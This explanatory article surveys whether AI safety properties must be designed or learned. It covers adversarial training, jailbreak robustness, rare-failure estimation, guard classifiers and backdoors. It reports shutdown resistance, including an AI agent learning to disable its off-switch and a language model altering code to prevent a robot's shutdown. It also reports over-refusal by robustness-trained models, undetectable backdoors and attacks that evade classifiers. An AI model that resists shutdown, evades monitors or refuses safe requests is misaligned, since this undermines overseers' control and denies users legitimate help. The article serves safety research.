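# Safety Properties Said to Require Explicit Design Rather Than Learning

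## What does it mean to say that a safety property must be designed?

Researchers build most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to fit data and nobody writes the rules it ends up following. Such systems have repeatedly outperformed hand-built ones. Some researchers nevertheless hold that certain safety properties, the features that keep a system from doing serious harm, will not come from data alone. They think someone has to build these properties in explicitly, as a rule, a checking program, a physical limit or a deliberate choice about how training works.

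Four properties come up most often in this dispute. A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, usually for every input in some set. Corrigibility means that a system lets people modify it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them, even when resisting would help it finish its task. Robustness to rare catastrophic inputs means that a system stays safe in situations too unusual to appear in training or testing. The fourth property is having enough evidence to support a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

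### The bitter lesson

The standard argument against building things into AI systems comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). Sutton concludes from seventy years of AI research that general methods which exploit more computation eventually outperform the alternatives by a large margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Researchers plan a project as if their computing budget were fixed, which makes human expertise the obvious way to gain an edge. A few years later, far more computation is available and the built-in expertise has become an obstacle.

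Sutton takes his examples from four fields. In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, dismaying researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, through search and learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-chosen features such as edges with neural networks that build in only convolution (applying one small filter across the whole image) and a few invariances. Sutton argues that built-in knowledge always helps at first, but then levels off and even holds back progress, and that the breakthrough comes from the opposite approach. He therefore advises building in "only the meta-methods", search and learning, and leaving the discoveries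 to the machine.

In all four fields, researchers can measure performance with a score, such as games won or words correctly transcribed. A chess program that blunders badly once in ten thousand games can still be the best in the world. Sutton does not discuss safety, or any requirement that a single failure would violate, so the history alone does not establish what happens to such requirements.

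Sutton's lesson is also compatible with some kinds of engineering. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes it as a warning against encoding knowledge of a particular domain. The textbook gives the transformer, the network architecture behind today's language models, as an example of engineering that fits the lesson, because it contains no facts about language and improves with more data and computation. A speed limit fits for a similar reason, since it contains no theory of how to drive. Sutton's warning applies more strongly when designers try to write down what counts as harm or obstruction, because those concepts are about as complex as any in human thought, and Sutton thinks simple hand-made accounts of such things fail.

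### What training optimises, and what it leaves out

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe how developers train one. During pre-training the network processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever it makes an error an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Afterwards developers refine the result, often with reinforcement learning. In the simplest case, with examples *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and desired answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training searches for weights θ that make the average error small:

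(1/n) · Σ loss(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A worst-case requirement, by contrast, is met only if f_θ(*x*) is acceptable for every *x* in a stated set, including inputs that appear nowhere in the sum. A network with an excellent average can still violate the requirement on one input.

A hypothetical delivery robot carries parcels along pavements. During training it earns points for each parcel delivered and loses a few for every second it takes. Its makers also have a specification, a precise statement of what the robot must and must not do. It must never exceed 1.5 metres per second, and when somebody reaches for its stop button, it must do nothing to prevent the press. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test worlds from DeepMind, explicitly distinguishes the points from the specification. Its agents observe a reward function R, while a hidden function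 R* scores what the designers actually want. The paper calls a case where R and R* differ a specification problem, and one where they agree but the agent must do well under difficult conditions a robustness problem.

The inputs a system receives in use can also differ from those it received in training or testing, as when a robot trained on dry streets is used in snow. This difference is called distribution shift. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an AI weather reporter trained on temperatures with a mean of 10°C and a standard deviation of 5°C. It then receives reports from hotter countries, with a mean of 20°C and a standard deviation of 4°C. If both sets of temperatures are normally distributed, half of the new readings are warmer than about 98% of the training readings.

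The robot's speed limit can be learned or designed. To get a learned limit, trainers subtract points whenever the robot speeds, until it stops speeding. The limit is then a pattern in the network's behaviour, spread over its weights. To get a designed limit, a programmer adds a line of code that sends the motor either the network's speed command or 1.5, whichever is lower. Anyone who reads that line can see that it never passes on a command above 1.5, whatever the network does. Engineers can go further and fit a motor too weak to reach a dangerous speed. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper that applies lessons from industrial disasters to AI, recommends this kind of "inherently safe" structure, in which the point of hazard does not exist, and finds that AI research neglects it.

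A safety property is "designed" in this sense if an explicit structure fixes it, whoever or whatever produced that structure. An AI system could write the same line of code as a human, and the line would be just as easy to check. Parts of the structure may even be learned. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn both a model of their environment and a symbolic abstraction that a verification program can analyse.

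The EU's Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction. It requires a third party to assess any safety component whose "self-evolving" behaviour relies on machine learning, according to a European Parliament summary. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency.

### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that a safety property "must be designed" may be making any of three claims. The impossibility claim is that no training can produce the property. The evidence claim is that even if training produces the property, tests of the finished system cannot show that it is there. The set-up claim is that the property depends on how training is set up, for example on what earns reward, so somebody has to choose the set-up beforehand. The delivery robot example shows that each claim can be true when the other two are false.

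Suppose the robot's power electronics fail and lock the motor at full throttle. The network can only send commands, and these no longer reach the wheels, so no setting of its weights can slow the robot. Training therefore cannot help, but a mechanical governor on the axle can still limit the speed. The impossibility claim is true here, and evidence is easy to get, since an engineer can lock the throttle on a test bench and see whether the governor works. Such cases are fairly narrow. Where the network's own outputs determine whether a safety property holds, some setting of the weights usually has the property, and training could in principle find it.

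*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) proves that no general procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs satisfy a given non-trivial standard of alignment. The theorem leaves open what training can produce. It also does not rule out proofs about particular models, and Melo and colleagues favour building systems out of parts already proven sound.

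Suppose the electronics work and the trainers use penalties to teach the speed limit so successfully that the network would never request more than 1.5 metres per second on any input. The network then has the property, but its makers cannot establish this by driving the robot around. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses a similar case. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its makers can conclude that the failure rate is probably below one per million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. That conclusion may no longer hold if other drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them. Dalrymple and colleagues also note that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated over several months, and that users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of release.

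The evidence is weaker still if a system can tell a test from ordinary use. For example, a robot might respect the limit only when an inspector is in view. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that under such conditions a finite set of behavioural tests cannot single out the system that complies everywhere. The one-line limiter mostly avoids this difficulty, because the engineers need to check only the line and the calibration of the wheels, not the network's behaviour.

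The stop button illustrates the set-up claim. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that installing a kill switch is not technically challenging, and that the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. Leike and colleagues built a small version of the problem in which an agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses a point at every step. The direct route passes through a cell where, half the time, an interruption freezes the agent until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A detour leads over a button that disables the interruption. If the direct route takes 10 steps and the detour 15, an agent that leaves the button alone scores 40 on a good run and −100 on an interrupted one, an average of −30. An agent that takes the detour scores 35 every time. Ordinary reward maximisation therefore teaches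 the agent to disable its off-switch, and more training makes it better at doing so.

A change in the arrangement removes the incentive. Let the operator override the agent's action for a while, instead of freezing it, and look at how two standard learning rules estimate the value of an action. Both add the reward *r* just received to a discounted value of what comes next, where *s′* is the next situation and γ the discount:

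- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a), the value of the best available next action
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), the value of the next action that actually occurs

When an operator intervenes, the operator's action replaces the agent's. Sarsa uses that action to update its value estimates, so it gives lower values to places where people tend to intervene, and the agent may learn to avoid them. Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available action, so the override doesn't bias them. Leike and colleagues report, from earlier work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, that Q-learning is therefore safely interruptible, while Sarsa has to be modified to be so. Training does produce the property here, so the impossibility claim fails. The evidence claim fails too, because an engineer could test the agent from every position in a grid of at most a hundred cells. The property is still designed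 in the sense that somebody had to choose the learning rule and the form of the interruption before training began.

The same thinking appears in work on much more capable systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes an AI that only makes predictions, and bases its safety argument on a training process that never rewards the predictor for the effects of its predictions on the world.

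Problems with stop buttons have also appeared outside grid environments. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had a language model control a robot dog patrolling a room with a large shutdown button. When the model saw someone press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials, for instance by altering the relevant code. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this rarer, though it still happened in simulation. The trials are evidence against relying on the button alone, but they do not support the impossibility claim, because a different way of training might have given a different result.

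### Two positions

Researchers who want safety built in rely mostly on the evidence claim. Dalrymple and colleagues note that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices must pass strict certification, and they want standards at least as strict for AI systems that could do comparable damage. They argue that any purely empirical evaluation assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs in use, and that powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. They instead want quantitative guarantees, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. They compare this with the history of bridge building, in which about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers gained a deeper theory.

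The position has known drawbacks. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a US National Science Foundation meeting, calls for safety as a "first-class design objective" but concedes that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), most attempts at safety by design either avoid neural networks or depart significantly from the standard methods for building the best models. Sutton's history gives some reason to expect such systems to fall behind.

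Other researchers expect training to supply most of what is needed for safety. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (2024) argues that safety problems closely tied to capability will shrink as capability grows, so safety researchers should work on the others. *The Sweet Lesson* draws a different conclusion from Sutton, arguing that a good safety method improves with more computation and that theory should work out whether the method would be safe in the limit.

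Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, holds a version of this view. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) treats safety as one more capability, which should improve with resources. Barak does not expect this to happen by itself, because markets and institutions adapt too slowly and no single insight will solve the problem. Barak argues that the aim should be "robust reasonable compliance" with a detailed specification written by humans, with as many nines of reliability as the stakes require (99.9% is three nines), but says that nobody yet knows how to achieve this. Barak's update, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), reports that more capable models have also become better aligned, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. It adds that adversarial attacks, dishonesty and reward hacking (earning a high training score in a way the designers did not intend) remain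 unsolved.

In Barak's programme, people design the rules and the monitoring, but training has to produce the compliance. He and Dalrymple and colleagues disagree about whether trained compliance can become reliable enough, and whether anyone could know that it had. Barak's comparison is with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines of reliability. The industry took fifty years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled by roughly two orders of magnitude. Throughout that time it had only one outcome to count, whether the aircraft landed safely, whereas a general-purpose AI system can fail in different ways across its many uses.

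## Why does good average performance not rule out rare disasters?

The average error that training minimises stands in for an average over everything the system might meet. Mathematicians write this wider average as an expectation E over a distribution D of inputs *x* and correct answers *y*. If L is the loss, the penalty for a single answer, a designer can aim at either of two targets:

- Average case: min_θ E_D[ L(θ, x, y) ]
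- Worst case: min_θ max_x∈S L(θ, x, y)

How often an input occurs affects the average, but not the maximum over the stated set S.

Suppose a system works perfectly except on one kind of input, which occurs with probability *p* and causes a loss of *M* each time. The system's average loss is *p* · *M*. An average loss of ε therefore shows only that *M* is at most ε/*p*, and this bound grows without limit as *p* shrinks. If *p* is one in a billion, an average loss of 0.001 is compatible with a loss of one million from a single failure. If *p* is zero, the average places no limit on *M*.

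Giving disasters an enormous penalty makes the true average reflect them, but it affects the average computed in training only if the training data contain a disaster. A failure with a frequency of one in a billion occurs an average of 0.1 times in 100 million training examples, so there is about a 90% chance that the data do not contain it and the size of the penalty has no effect. Testing has the same limitation. A system that fails once in ten million uses will fail about 100 times in a billion uses, but it has about a 90% chance of passing a million random tests without an error. Testers will therefore probably miss the problem unless they can infer the failure rate from something other than observed failures.

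All of this assumes that inputs arrive by chance. An attacker who knows one input that causes the failure can submit it every time, making the failure rate 100% no matter how rare that input is under D.

### Where averages are enough

Rare failures do little harm in some uses. In *low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. A delivery robot that leaves parcels at the wrong door is an example. When its surroundings change, it will make mistakes for a while, but its makers will retrain it on the new cases and the total harm will stay small. Nobody needs to anticipate the difficult cases, because the system can learn from them as they occur. This approach is not enough for a robot that might knock someone into traffic, because retraining it afterward would not undo the injury.

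Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, and let *k* be the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on the latest data. Over *T* decisions, the aim is for the system to lose at most a constant times ρ*k*√*T* more than a system that always does what people want. If ρ*k* is £100 and the constant is 1, the permitted average loss is £1 per decision over 10,000 decisions and 10p per decision over a million. If a single decision can destroy everything of value, ρ is as large as the total at stake, so the bound doesn't rule out any loss.

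Learning theory guarantees a bound of this form only for convex (bowl-shaped) losses, which neural networks do not have. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks, on heuristic grounds. He also points out that low stakes do not ensure safety, because a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small steps, none of which humans understand.

Both ρ and *k* depend as much on the setup around the system as on the system itself. A speed limiter reduces the damage the robot's worst decision can do, and faster retraining shortens the wait for a correction. Design can therefore turn some high-stakes problems into low-stakes ones, which ordinary training handles well.

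### Training on the worst inputs found

People who expect training to supply safety have a good reply to the argument from averages. Averaging is a feature of one objective, and nothing obliges a learning system to use it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst case inside the objective:

min_θ E_D[ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

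Here S is a set of permitted changes δ to an input. In the usual version for small photographs, S lets every pixel change by up to 8/255 of its range. In adversarial training, the inner part searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. It repeatedly adjusts the change in the direction that raises the loss, and brings it back into S whenever it falls outside. The outer part then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can make the network misclassify it.

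Training reduces the loss of the worst change the search found, which may be lower than the true maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found maxima with very similar losses. This is encouraging, but they concede that isolated, much higher maxima may exist. The formula still averages over the starting inputs *x*. Somebody also has to choose *S* beforehand, which is an instance of the set-up claim.

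Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, tested adversarial training on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation that injured a character. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier let through, partly by hand and partly with software, and the team retrained the classifier on what they found. The average time needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the software and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. On an ordinary test set with 2,447 injurious continuations, the classifier missed two both before and after adversarial training, so the average-case test did not detect a change that had about doubled the time needed to find a failure. The researchers still found failures that were more blatant than the contractors' finds, and the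 classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless text.

More computation helps, though perhaps not enough. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary classifiers are right almost 100% of the time. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% on adversarially altered photographs, and their scaling laws predicted a plateau near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance with the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available. Humans also scored only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered photographs no longer showed what their labels claimed. Those photographs had no right answer, so neither training nor design could satisfy a requirement to classify them correctly.

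For language models the permitted inputs are harder to describe. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, separate two errors. Search error means missing the worst variant of a known request, while coverage error means that the training set lacks whole regions of ordinary language. They reduce coverage error by using a generative model to write many varied training requests. They prove that if the generator's distribution is within ε of the real one, and no loss exceeds *M*, the measured risk is within 2*M*ε of the true risk. This bound is useful when *M* is modest, but if *M* is the loss from a catastrophe, ε must be very small for the bound to be useful.

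Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, improved on this method in October 2026. Their model answers an adversarial version of a request while a frozen copy, which sees only the plain request, supplies the preferred next word at each point. The model thus learns to turn back after it has begun an unsafe answer, as well as to open with a refusal. They tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on 100 harmful requests that they had kept out of training, and counted a request as broken if any of five types of attack succeeded:

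| Version of the model | Harmful requests broken | Safe but alarming-sounding requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 84% |
| Method of Hu and colleagues | 44% | 50% |
| Adversarial self-distillation | 14% | 31% |
| Both methods | 1% | 35% |

The final column shows a serious drawback. The most robust versions refuse about two thirds of the safe requests that merely sound dangerous. *CHASE* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Training against an attacker that also learns made the model robust to other types of attack, but the model refused more than 70% of safe prompts that used figurative language.

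Akhondzadeh and colleagues also prove that if training never visits the opening words of an unsafe answer, two models can have exactly the same training loss even though one always recovers from that opening and the other never does. The proof treats the model's behaviour at each point as independent, whereas real networks share weights and often generalise to points they have not visited. The learned approach depends on this generalisation, which the training loss does not measure.

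Developers of self-driving cars use coverage-driven verification to look systematically for untested situations. Engineers list the dimensions of a situation, such as weather, road type and the behaviour of other drivers. They combine these dimensions two at a time, randomise the rest, and record how often each combination has come up and how often the car failed. Combinations with few tests or with failures get more tests and more training. Six dimensions of five values each give 15,625 full combinations but only 375 pairs of values, which makes the method practical. Some engineers propose the same for AI agents, with dimensions such as the agent's role and the kind of temptation it faces. The method finds gaps only along the dimensions that somebody thought to list, and it suits accidents better than attacks, because an adversary can deliberately seek out the one combination that fails.

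### Larger models and longer reasoning

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested models from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks, and found that without safety training, increasing their size did not reliably make them more robust. In one model family, attacks on a film-review classifier succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, but on spam detection a fifty-fold increase in size made attacks more successful. Adversarial training worked much better, cutting attack success on several tasks from over 90% to under 20% in five rounds and to below 5% with further rounds.

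For a model of any fixed size, doubling both the attacker's and the defender's computation would still leave the attacker better off. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually win if the trend continues. Larger models also kept more of their robustness against a moderately different kind of attack, but no model reliably kept it against a very different one.

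Reasoning time is another resource that can improve compliance. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had two early OpenAI reasoning models reason for longer, with no adversarial training for the tasks. On tasks with an unambiguous rule, such as arithmetic with a misleading message inserted, the attack success rate fell towards zero in many cases. On requests where even people disagree about what the policy forbids, attackers kept finding loopholes and longer reasoning did not always help. This fits co-author Boaz Barak's view that compliance can improve with resources, but someone still has to write a clear specification.

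Later studies found limits to this result. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but extra reasoning made the models less robust when the adversary could read it. According to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, because it works best when the attacked input resembles the training data.

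### Learned classifiers as guards

Developers can also leave the main model unchanged and train another system to monitor it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. A linear probe, a weighted sum of the main model's internal activity, screens every conversation using almost no extra compute. It passes anything suspicious to a classifier that uses more compute, so the probe can be oversensitive. The full system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor. Testers spent over 1,700 hours attacking it, and no attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would give.

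For a learned defence, this is strong evidence, and it comes from people who were trying to cause failures. But it only covers the failures those people found in the time they had. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that attackers can still evade deployed classifiers. They recommend that safety cases not assume a successful attack makes the model less capable.

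Such guards combine learning with design. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open-weight classifier whose developers write a constitution before generating any training data. Each rule states what to block and which legitimate uses, such as journalism or victim support, to allow. Training then teaches the classifier to apply these human-written rules to each input.

Guards also improve with scale. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes on 20 models with between 32 and a million labelled examples. Their error measure is the chance that a probe ranks a harmless example above a harmful one. On judging whether statements are true, with a million labels, it fell from 0.18 on a model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 on one with 72 billion, following the law

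E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Each doubling of the model removes about 14% of the error. Halving the error therefore takes a model about 23 times larger, and cutting it to a tenth takes one about 35,000 times larger, if the law holds that far. The measure is itself an average over test examples, so even a very low value would not exclude an input that the probe always gets wrong.

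### A limit on checking robustness

A buyer may want to know whether a finished model is robust, regardless of how it was made. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest contractor hired to train a classifier can return one that performs normally but contains a backdoor. Anyone who holds a secret key can choose the classifier's answer for any input by altering that input slightly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one.

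The assumptions depend on what the client can inspect. If the client can only submit inputs and read outputs, the theorem covers any classifier and assumes that secure digital signatures exist. If the client also sees the weights and training data, the proof covers only certain simple learning methods and assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve particular mathematical problems. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that even if someone invented a training method that produced perfectly robust classifiers, a dishonest contractor could supply a lookalike in which every input has a harmful neighbour, and no efficient test would reveal the difference.

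The theorem supports the evidence claim when the supplier is untrusted. It does not imply that honest training produces such backdoors. How the backdoor gets in also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that when a trigger reaches a model only through the labels of poisoned training data, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the trigger.

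Goldwasser and colleagues suggest defences that do not depend on detecting anything. A client can add random noise to each input, which helps if the client knows how large the harmful alterations may be. The client can instead supply the random numbers for training and demand a proof that the contractor ran the agreed procedure. Producing that proof takes considerably more computation than the training. This approach also works only when the contractor contributes computing power and the client already knows how the model should be trained.

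## Can failures too rare to observe be estimated and trained away?

Suppose testers run a system *n* times and see no failures. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and therefore p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Establishing a bound of one failure in a million takes three million runs without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one run fails. A system that meets this bound could still fail a thousand times in a billion uses.

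Safety evaluations are often far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini trained not to scheme showed no misgrading in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, that result is compatible with a failure rate as high as about one in 930 runs.

The calculation also raises 1 − *p* to the power *n*, which is valid only if the runs are independent and *p* stays the same from testing to use. Three million variations on a thousand prompts provide much less evidence than three million prompts drawn separately, because variations on one prompt tend to succeed or fail together. A new group of users, or an attacker, can change *p*, and then the bound no longer applies.

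Estimating a failure rate takes even more runs than bounding it. An estimate accurate to about 10% needs roughly 100 observed failures. If a failure happens once in a billion runs, that takes about 10¹¹ runs, so researchers have looked for ways to learn about failures without waiting for them to happen.

### Forecasting from near misses

A language model usually picks each word at random, using probabilities it has computed, so a prompt it refuses once may work on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces a given bad behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. Even when no test prompt has produced the behaviour, some will have higher elicitation probabilities than others, and the pattern among the highest can support a forecast of the behaviour.

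The method measures the elicitation probability of every test prompt and keeps the ten highest. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that in many cases Q(n) follows a power law on a logarithmic scale:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The ten highest values determine *C* and *k*, and the formula then gives Q(n) for a much larger *n*. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top prompt in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in prompts, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the top prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the top prompt in 100,000. A small test that produced no failures would then be enough to forecast serious problems at scale.

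Jones and colleagues tried this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models, using machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

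Most of these tests tracked the probability of one particular sentence, because that takes little compute. A more realistic test counted any answer containing a key term. In 75% of cases, the forecasts in that test correctly predicted whether at least one prompt would succeed more than half the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous. If 100,000 prompts each have a one-in-100,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

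Forecasting reduces the number of test prompts needed but still relies on the assumption that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. The attackers in these experiments did not adapt to the model's answers. The forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude more prompts than the test set, so their accuracy over billions of prompts is unknown.

### Making failures more common

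Importance sampling, a much older technique, makes the failure common and then corrects for having done so. Researchers draw outputs *y* from an altered distribution *q* in which failures are frequent. They weight each failure by the ratio of its original probability *p*(y) to its altered one:

estimate = (1/N) · Σ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] · 1[yᵢ is a failure]

If a model fails once in a million runs and the altered version fails half the time, a typical failure has a weight of about two in a million. Half the runs contribute that weight and the rest contribute zero, so the average over a few hundred runs is about one in a million.

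The difficulty is finding a good *q*. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train a copy of the model to fail by adjusting its weights to raise some quantity that goes along with the failure. They penalise the copy for drifting away from the original, and change the strength of the penalty during training. They test the method on harmless events whose true probability they can work out by other means, mostly whether a particular word appears in a short text. For GPT-2 events with a probability between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in texts of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), the method needed about 1,100 outputs to estimate the probability within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even counting the training of the copy, the method reduced computation about 950-fold. The reduction was 11-fold at best when three words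 had to appear in any order, and for relatively common events plain sampling took less computation.

Importance sampling tends to underestimate the probability of failure when the altered model fails in only some of the ways the original can. If a failure can happen in two equally likely ways and the altered model produces only one of them, the estimate will usually be half the true value, and the sample will contain no sign of the error. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights are not proof that the altered model covers ways of failing that nobody has seen.

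Reichherzer and colleagues derive their altered model from safety training itself. Fine-tuning that suppresses a failure shifts the model's word probabilities, and they shift them in the opposite direction, past the original model, until the failure is common. In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked to write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and the altered model wrote insecure code in 124 of 1,024 runs. From the word probabilities in those failures, the method computes how much the logarithm of the failure rate changes per step, then extrapolates in a straight line back to the fine-tuned model. For instance, if each step divided the rate by five, the 5.5 steps back would reduce it from 12% to about 1.7 in 100,000.

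On one harder coding task, none of the programs in a reference set of real failures appeared among the amplified ones. Importance sampling gave about 1/77 of the true rate, while the straight line came within a third of it. But nothing guarantees that the line stays straight, and on other tasks it gave one estimate that was eight times too low and another that was five times too high.

A different strategy splits a rare event into a chain of likelier ones. If reaching the failure means passing levels L₁ to L_K in turn, then

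P(failure) = P(L₁) · P(L₂ | L₁) · … · P(L_K | L_(K−1))

A one-in-a-million event can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance, and a few thousand samples are enough to estimate all six probabilities. After each stage, the researchers discard the samples that failed to reach it and copy the ones that did.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do something similar while the model is writing. They pause at checkpoints, group the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end badly, and copy texts in the groups that have few, dividing the probability weight among the copies so that the total stays the same. Because every word still comes from the original model, they can reuse the same texts if they later widen the definition of failure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*,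 Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to the network's internal activity. They define each level by how close the activity comes to producing a chosen word, and move the copies according to a fitted statistical description of normal activity.

| Study | Models | Rarest event checked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | 1 in a billion | On GPT-2's rarest events, 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15, from 128 outputs each |
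| Reichherzer and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | About 1 in 100,000 | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Parulekar and Liu | Models with 1, 2 and 4 layers | 1 in a billion | Centred near the truth, with wide scatter from word to word |
| Liu and colleagues | TinyStories-33M | About 1 in 80,000 | Average of 40 runs within 1–4% for the best versions, but single runs scattered by more than the estimate itself |
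| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 400 | Average of five runs 14–26% off |

Researchers can check an estimate only where they already know the true value, which is why the one-in-a-billion results concern small models and trivial events. None of these tests involves a catastrophe or a long series of actions by a frontier model. The reduction in samples needed also varies a great deal. On TinyStories, Liu and colleagues needed, at best, about half as many samples as plain sampling.

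### Deducing a probability from the network's structure

All of these methods draw samples of some kind. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to deduce the probability of a failure from the structure of the network. ARC's *Competing with sampling*, written in 2025, starts from a simple plan. Developers build a catastrophe detector *C*, which labels each output of the model *M* as catastrophic (1) or not (0). They then search for a distribution *D* of inputs that makes catastrophes likely, while training the model to make them unlikely:

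min_M max_D E_x∼D[ C(M(x)) ]

This is a form of adversarial training that uses the probability of a catastrophe instead of an example of one. Estimating that probability by sampling would be far too slow, so ARC looks for shortcuts in the network's structure. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each has a probability of one in a million, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three separate probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas sampling the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸.

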